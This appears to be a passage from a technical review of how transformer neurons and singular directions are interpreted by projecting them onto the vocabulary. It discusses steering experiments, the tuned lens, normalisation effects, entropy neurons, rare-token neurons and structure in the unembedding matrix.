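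The result at normal strength is the most informative. A few directions carry enough of the difference to reverse most "he" predictions, but most "she" predictions stay the same and must also depend on something else. The paper's statement that the interventions flip the pronouns perfectly is true only with amplification. Because the interventions are applied after the last layer, a large enough change along a direction that favours *she* over *he* is almost certain to make *she* more likely than *he*. None of the four swap experiments used random directions as a control.

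### Feedforward directions

The paper offers much less evidence for feedforward layers. It plots the learned switches for W_in and W_out on the indirect-object task, but it lists no tokens for those directions and reports no swaps. The percentages in the first table combine attention and feedforward matrices, which each contribute about half of the directions. Keeping 8.7 per cent overall could therefore mean keeping anywhere from none to about 17 per cent of the feedforward directions.

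The researchers acknowledge that their method does not fully separate a direction's causal role from its correlation with the task. For value matrices, the contribution analysis in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* gives more direct evidence.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the steering effect of one value vector with that of a singular direction in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of how GPT-2 medium produces toxic text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's last layer, which gave them a single direction for toxicity. They then stacked the 128 value vectors most similar to this direction into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition.

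The token lists for both the value vectors and the singular directions had recognisable themes. One value vector promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as *delusional*, *hypocritical* and *arrogant*. The list for the first singular direction contained insults and obscenities, and the lists for the next two were mostly about sex.

Lee and colleagues then subtracted a multiple of one vector at a time from the residual stream at the last layer, using 1,199 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. They chose the multiples so that perplexity on ordinary text stayed similar.

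| Vector subtracted | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| One value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| First singular direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |

The singular direction reduced toxicity more than the single neuron did, but raised perplexity slightly more. It came from decomposing 128 vectors from several layers, which the researchers had selected for their similarity to the probe, rather than from decomposing one layer's value matrix. Vectors chosen this way share a component, so the first singular direction should lie close to it, and averaging the vectors might have worked equally well. The probe itself did best, which also suggests that the singular direction worked by recovering something like it. The experiment does show that decomposing a chosen group of related neurons can produce a direction that is both readable and effective.

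### How much of the output lies along a direction

Manvi and Tajreen did decompose complete value matrices, in their comparison of blocks, whole matrices and single neurons in Gemma-2-2B. If y is the layer's output at one token and u is a direction of length one, their "write energy" score is

L(u) = average over tokens of (y·u)² / ‖y‖², minus the same average for a random direction.

For example, if the output is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the share is 9/25, or 0.36. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has an expected share of about 0.0004.

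Directions from blocks of neurons scored far higher than the others, but largely because they overlap. Their scores averaged 0.107 at layer 6, so the scores of 36 such directions add up to about 3.9, although the whole output is only 1.

The comparison put single neurons at a disadvantage because Manvi and Tajreen chose them by the length of their value vectors. Ranking neurons by the length of what they actually write, as Geva and colleagues did when measuring promotion, would make the comparison fairer.

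Manvi and Tajreen also ran a test that avoids the double counting. For each token, they picked eight block directions and found the combination of them closest to the layer's output. With one direction available per block, these combinations accounted for 54 percentage points more of the output than random directions did at layer 6, and 48 points more at layer 12. They ran this test only on blocks, so it doesn't rank the three methods.

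The amount written along a direction does not determine its meaning or importance. A small component may make the model predict *he* rather than *she*. Manvi and Tajreen write that "energy lift is not human meaning", and they attach no labels to their directions.

They also report that all 182 weight matrices they tested passed their checks. This is weak evidence, because they set the pass marks themselves and some were very low. For example, block directions never had to beat random ones by more than 0.005. Their program also tried different block sizes for each matrix and kept the best result that passed.

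### Agreement between steering and the token list

Another experiment by Manvi and Tajreen is more useful for judging token lists. They added a block direction, multiplied by two, to the residual stream just after the layer that writes it, and measured the change in every token's score at the last position, averaged over up to eight short texts. They compared these changes with the direction's vocabulary projection using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rank all tokens in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They did the same for the matrices through which attention layers write.

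| Layers | Feedforward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the token list of a feedforward direction predicts almost nothing about the effect of adding that direction. Agreement between the two then rises unevenly, reaching 0.91 in the last layer. This is expected, because only the final normalisation comes between that feedforward layer and the unembedding matrix. The attention output of layer 25 still passes through that layer's feedforward part, which may explain its lower score.

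The correlation covers all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, but people read only the ends of the list, so the top tokens could be accurate even where the correlation is 0.3. Manvi and Tajreen also measured the overlap between the two top-20 lists, but their depth curve shows only the correlation.

The experiment used block directions, but a neuron's value vector and a singular direction pass through the same later layers, so there is no obvious reason why either should keep its meaning better. The curve does affect how strongly the steering results test the token lists. Lee and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both made their changes at the end of the model, where the lists were almost certain to predict the effect. Geva and colleagues ran a harder test when they switched on the ten polite neurons, because most of those neurons had several layers above them that could have altered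 the effect.

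## Where reading through the unembedding matrix fails

A direction's token list may make no sense because the direction mixes several concepts, as Millidge and Black suspect most neurons do, or because it does one clear thing that token scores don't show. Switching between neurons and singular directions can only help with the first problem. Researchers have studied the second mainly in neurons and in the residual stream as a whole, so most of the conclusions here about singular directions are inferences.

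### Early layers

An early layer's output has to be useful to the layers above it, but those layers can turn it into token scores later, so it can hold information in forms that the unembedding matrix does not decode. This fits the steering results from Gemma, where the token lists of early directions predicted almost nothing about their effects. Early neurons still respond to identifiable patterns, which Geva and colleagues' 2020 study found for keys in every layer.

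*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in most layers, the logit lens's average prediction was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own, roughly as if a typical token had a sixteenth or less of the probability it should have. The covariance of the residual stream's coordinates also drifted with depth, often changing sharply at the final layer.

Token lists from early layers can even look like random draws. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in these layers are mostly outside the thousand most frequent, probably just because there are so many such tokens. They make up 98 per cent of a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

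An experiment by Dar and colleagues may show the same mismatch in value vectors. They fine-tuned the top three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the changes in the weights onto the vocabulary. The changes in the keys, and in three of the four attention matrices, often gave words like *amazing*, *masterpiece* and *incompetence*. The changes in the value vectors and the attention output matrix did not, which the researchers found curious. This is probably because a classification head had replaced the unembedding matrix. The value vectors then only had to produce output that the new head could use, and projecting them through the old matrix could not show what that output meant to the new head.

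The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which scores the stream x as E(Tx + b). Each layer has its own matrix T and vector b, trained to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes T as the identity matrix plus a correction, so a correction of zero gives the logit lens.

One could apply T to a value vector and read E T v_i, leaving out b because it does not depend on what the neuron adds. This would be an extrapolation, because T is trained on complete stream vectors. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) consider such methods applicable only to the stream between layers.

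The correction also has a drawback. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. Suppose an early neuron records that the last word was *New*. A tuned lens might give *York*, the likely next word, instead of what the neuron records.

The outputs of neurons and singular directions pass through the same later layers, so the mismatch should distort the token readings of both about equally. Researchers can instead look at the texts that produce a strong response in either. For a singular direction, these are the texts on which m·p_j is large. Millidge and Black's counts did not involve finding such texts.

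### What the final normalisation changes

The derivation of the vocabulary projection leaves out the normalisation before the unembedding. *Sharing Matters* (2024), a study of neurons across languages, repeats the derivation without this step. Dar and colleagues accept that, strictly, the projection should include it for GPT-2, but they found that weights were readable without it.

GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. If γ is the list of weights and β the list of constants, the score of token w is

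e′_w·x / s + e_w·β.

Here e′_w is the row e_w with each coordinate multiplied by its weight in γ and the mean of the results then subtracted. This folds the weights and the centring into the unembedding matrix exactly. The corrected projection of a value vector v_i is the list of scores e′_w·v_i, which can rank tokens differently from e_w·v_i.

Another kind of centring subtracts the average token embedding from every row of E. This shifts all of a direction's scores by the same amount, so the order of the list does not change. Dar and colleagues found it useful for the reverse task of averaging several tokens' embeddings and searching for matching value vectors.

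The constants in β do not affect what a neuron adds to the scores. But passing a value vector through the complete normalisation, as Katz and Belinkov's definition of the logit lens implies, also adds e_w·β to the score of each token w. All the resulting token lists share this term, which matters most for vectors whose own scores are small.

Folding causes an extra problem for singular directions. Suppose two value vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), *tea* is (1, 0), *bridge* is (0, 1), and γ is (2, 1). The example omits centring, as the RMSNorm of Llama models does. Applying γ changes the first neuron's scores for *tea* and *bridge* from 2 and 1 to 4 and 1. It changes the second neuron's scores from 1 and 2 to 2 and 2, so *bridge* no longer scores higher than *tea*. The scores are the same whether we apply γ to the embeddings or to the value vectors.

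For singular directions, it matters whether we apply γ before or after the decomposition. If we decompose the original value vectors and then apply γ to the embeddings, the second singular direction mainly promotes *tea* (*tea* 1.41, *bridge* −0.71). If we apply γ to the value vectors first, it mainly suppresses *bridge* (*tea* 0.40, *bridge* −0.92). The results differ because singular value decomposition depends on lengths and angles, which rescaling by γ changes. The order also matters for a tuned lens, because T changes lengths and angles too. This follows from the algebra, but we would have to measure how much the token lists differ in a trained model.

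Dividing by s cannot be folded in, because s depends on everything in the stream. When a neuron adds m_i v_i, the standard deviation changes from s to s′, and the token's score (leaving out the constant) becomes

e′_w·x / s′ + m_i e′_w·v_i / s′.

The second term is the neuron's token list, up to a scale factor. The first term shows that the neuron also rescales everything already in the stream. Suppose *coffee*, *tea* and *bridge* have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. A neuron that doubles s without favouring any token halves the scores, and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The neuron has made the prediction less confident, even though every token scores zero on its list.

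Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared each attention head's effect on the correct token's score in GPT-2 small with an estimate that held s fixed. The estimate was off by 49 per cent of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without dividing by s. Some of the original model's error comes from raising or lowering all scores together, so the ranking of tokens may be more accurate than the 49 per cent figure suggests.

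### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons work mainly through this rescaling. Katz and Belinkov noticed that each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium has at least one neuron that ranks among the 100 most active more than 85 per cent of the time. These neurons have unusually long value vectors, but their vocabulary projections are close to uniform. They suggested that these neurons add a kind of constant to the residual stream.

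Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out what such neurons do in the last layer, where no later layer processes their output. They call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, they found that about a dozen of the unembedding matrix's 768 singular values are close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along the corresponding singular directions, where even a long vector hardly changes any token's score.

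The researchers then replaced each neuron's coefficient with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the normalisation scale free to vary and with it held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two changes in loss were about the same. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of the six, fixing the scale removed most of the effect. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 medium. Replacing the coefficients of three such neurons made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without the division.

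When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage, GPT-2 became much more confident the second time. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its first-pass average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions further, by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This slightly raises its loss when it is right and reduces its loss when it is confidently wrong.

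Researchers have also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), base models and their post-trained versions have nearly the same entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether these neurons also help regulate copying from the context.

These neurons are good units of analysis and have a specific function, but reading their value vectors through the unembedding matrix doesn't reveal it. Sorting the token scores still produces a list, because sorting ignores how small the scores are. If a value vector's component along the directions that the matrix maps to nearly zero is 90 per cent as long as the whole vector, the list depends mostly on the remaining component, which is 44 per cent as long as the whole vector.

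Such a list may even have a theme. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a vector that reproduces the average frequency of each token, then removed one singular direction of the unembedding matrix at a time. In Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, the scores of the 100 most frequent tokens changed most when the removed direction had one of the largest or smallest singular values. This may help explain why, in each layer, at least one of Katz and Belinkov's always-active neurons gives a list of function words, though the constants in β could contribute too.

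Entropy neurons may cause more trouble for singular directions than for single neurons. A value vector five times as long as another has 25 times the weight in the decomposition, so a few entropy neurons could dominate some of the leading directions in the last layer. A researcher who read those directions first would find little of interest. But GPT-2 small has only about a dozen near-zero directions, so the decomposition might confine the problem to a few token lists and leave the others clearer. One could check this by measuring how much of each q_j lies along the near-zero directions.

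Reading through the unembedding matrix can also fail for SAE features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that lie along the matrix's near-zero directions. Some of them change the entropy of the predictions far more than random features do, while others have little effect.

In lower layers, vectors that hardly affect token scores can act through attention instead. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies the 5 per cent of the unembedding matrix's singular directions with the smallest singular values in Llama 2. In the 13-billion-parameter model, feedforward layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely along those directions. Attention heads that aren't useful in a given context then attend to that token, which adds little that would disturb the prediction.

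Cancedda removed different parts of this layer's output and found that the model predicted text poorly unless the weakest 5 per cent of directions were kept. Swapping those components between texts at every position except the first did not make its predictions poor. A token list for the vector, whether obtained from neurons or from singular directions, would show nothing of the vector's purpose.

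### Common and rare tokens

Other neurons affect token scores directly, but the tokens they promote share no theme that a reader would recognise. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of Pythia and GPT-2 models that raise or lower every token's score according to the logarithm of its frequency. One neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Its list of promoted tokens might look like unrelated rare words, but the neuron brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

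Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, searched the last feedforward layer for neurons that matter for rare words. They replaced each neuron's coefficient with its average and measured the change in loss on English words in the less frequent half of Pythia's vocabulary. In Pythia-410M, 1.7 per cent of neurons had far more influence than the general trend predicted. Some of these boost rare tokens and others suppress them.

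In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same researchers repeated the analysis on more Pythia and GPT-2 models with a stricter definition of rarity. About 1 per cent of neurons were unusually influential for rare tokens, and no such group appeared for common ones. The rare-token neurons also tended to fire in coordination. In Pythia-2.8B, describing 95 per cent of the variation in their activity took 0.72 dimensions per neuron, compared with 0.89 for random neurons.

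Both studies chose neurons by their effect on the loss, so they don't show whether one could have found those neurons from token lists. Their measure also includes effects through the normalisation, so some of the influential neurons may be entropy neurons. The absence of a similar group for common tokens makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Researchers who read only the top of a neuron's token list can miss the words it suppresses. In a model with GELU, a neuron's coefficient is never strongly negative, so a neuron that suppresses certain words must have them at the bottom of its list. The words at the top may be incidental. Suppression causes less trouble for singular directions because researchers usually read both ends of their lists. Doing the same for neurons would fix the problem.

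Coordinated firing seems to be a reason to combine neurons. But singular value decomposition ignores when neurons fire, so it may not recover the groups that Liu and colleagues found. Shafran and colleagues' factorisation of neuron coefficients is better suited to finding such groups.

### Structure in the unembedding matrix itself

A direction without a clear function can also give a readable list, because the unembedding matrix itself groups related tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Hisashi Miyashita took the 30 leading singular directions of this matrix in three models and read the top 20 tokens of each. In GPT-OSS-120B, one direction gives software terms such as *Instances*, *Arguments* and *Dependencies*, and another gives *Colours*, *Ages* and *Batteries*. Gemma-2-2B has one for French plural adjectives and one for adverbs such as *Ironically*, *obviously* and *inevitably*.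 Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B give Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning.

Miyashita also measured coherence, the average cosine similarity between the rows of a direction's top tokens. The last column of the table gives the share of tokens that a separate score flags as possibly under-trained.

| Model | First singular value divided by second | Average coherence | Possibly under-trained tokens |
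|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.90 | 0.14 | 4.88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.82 | 0.39 | 2.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.92 | 0.25 | 3.87% |

Tokens can have high coherence without being related. Some of the coherence comes from sorting by similarity, as with the phrases chosen for CLIP's singular vectors. A component common to all rows would also raise every cosine in the model. Such a component seems likely in Gemma and Qwen because their first singular values are so large.

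The score for under-trained tokens is the sum of the sizes of a token's entries across all the singular directions, each multiplied by that direction's singular value. Tokens that seldom or never occur in training can score very low. In GPT-OSS-120B, the low-scoring tokens include unused tokens, Chinese gambling spam and a token already known to cause strange outputs. Many of Qwen's lowest-scoring tokens have nearly the same score. Miyashita treats low-scoring tokens only as candidates for under-trained tokens, since some are legitimate rare words.

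A low score generally means a short row, so the token's score on most directions is close to zero. Such tokens can still reach the top of a list. If a direction points away from a component that all the well-trained rows share, the well-trained tokens get negative scores, and the under-trained ones, with scores near zero, rank above them. This may contribute to the list of common and rare tokens in the first singular direction of a value matrix. It would affect typical neurons less, since the component that value vectors share can be small in each of them. Under-trained tokens don't always have short rows, though. The glitch tokens that misled ROTATE had very long ones.

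Frequent tokens can also recur across many lists. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five models 50,000 short texts from each of three collections. In every case, at least one token was among the ten most likely continuations of more than 10,000 texts. This is sensible for predictions, since words like *the* and *and* are often right. But a value vector is not a prediction, and if the same tokens top the lists of many unrelated vectors, they reveal little about any one vector. Counting how often each token tops the lists of random directions would show which tokens to discount.

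Part of any direction's readability must therefore come from the unembedding matrix. The tokens of Geva and colleagues' random vectors fitted patterns less than half as often as those of real neurons. This gives a rough idea of the matrix's contribution, though the random vectors' score also includes patterns that annotators imagined. The contribution could differ between models. For a random direction, each singular direction of the unembedding matrix contributes to the token scores in proportion to its singular value. The squared contribution of the first singular direction is about 35 times that of the second in Qwen, 15 times in Gemma and 4 times in GPT-OSS-120B, although the many weaker directions together may still outweigh the first.

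The random score is too low a baseline if trained directions lie closer than random ones to the strongest directions of the unembedding matrix. One could test this by setting the matrix's singular values to the same number, leaving the near-zero ones unchanged, and checking which themes remain in the token lists for neurons and singular directions. If a theme disappeared, its presence in the original list would be weak evidence that the feedforward layer had learned to group those tokens.
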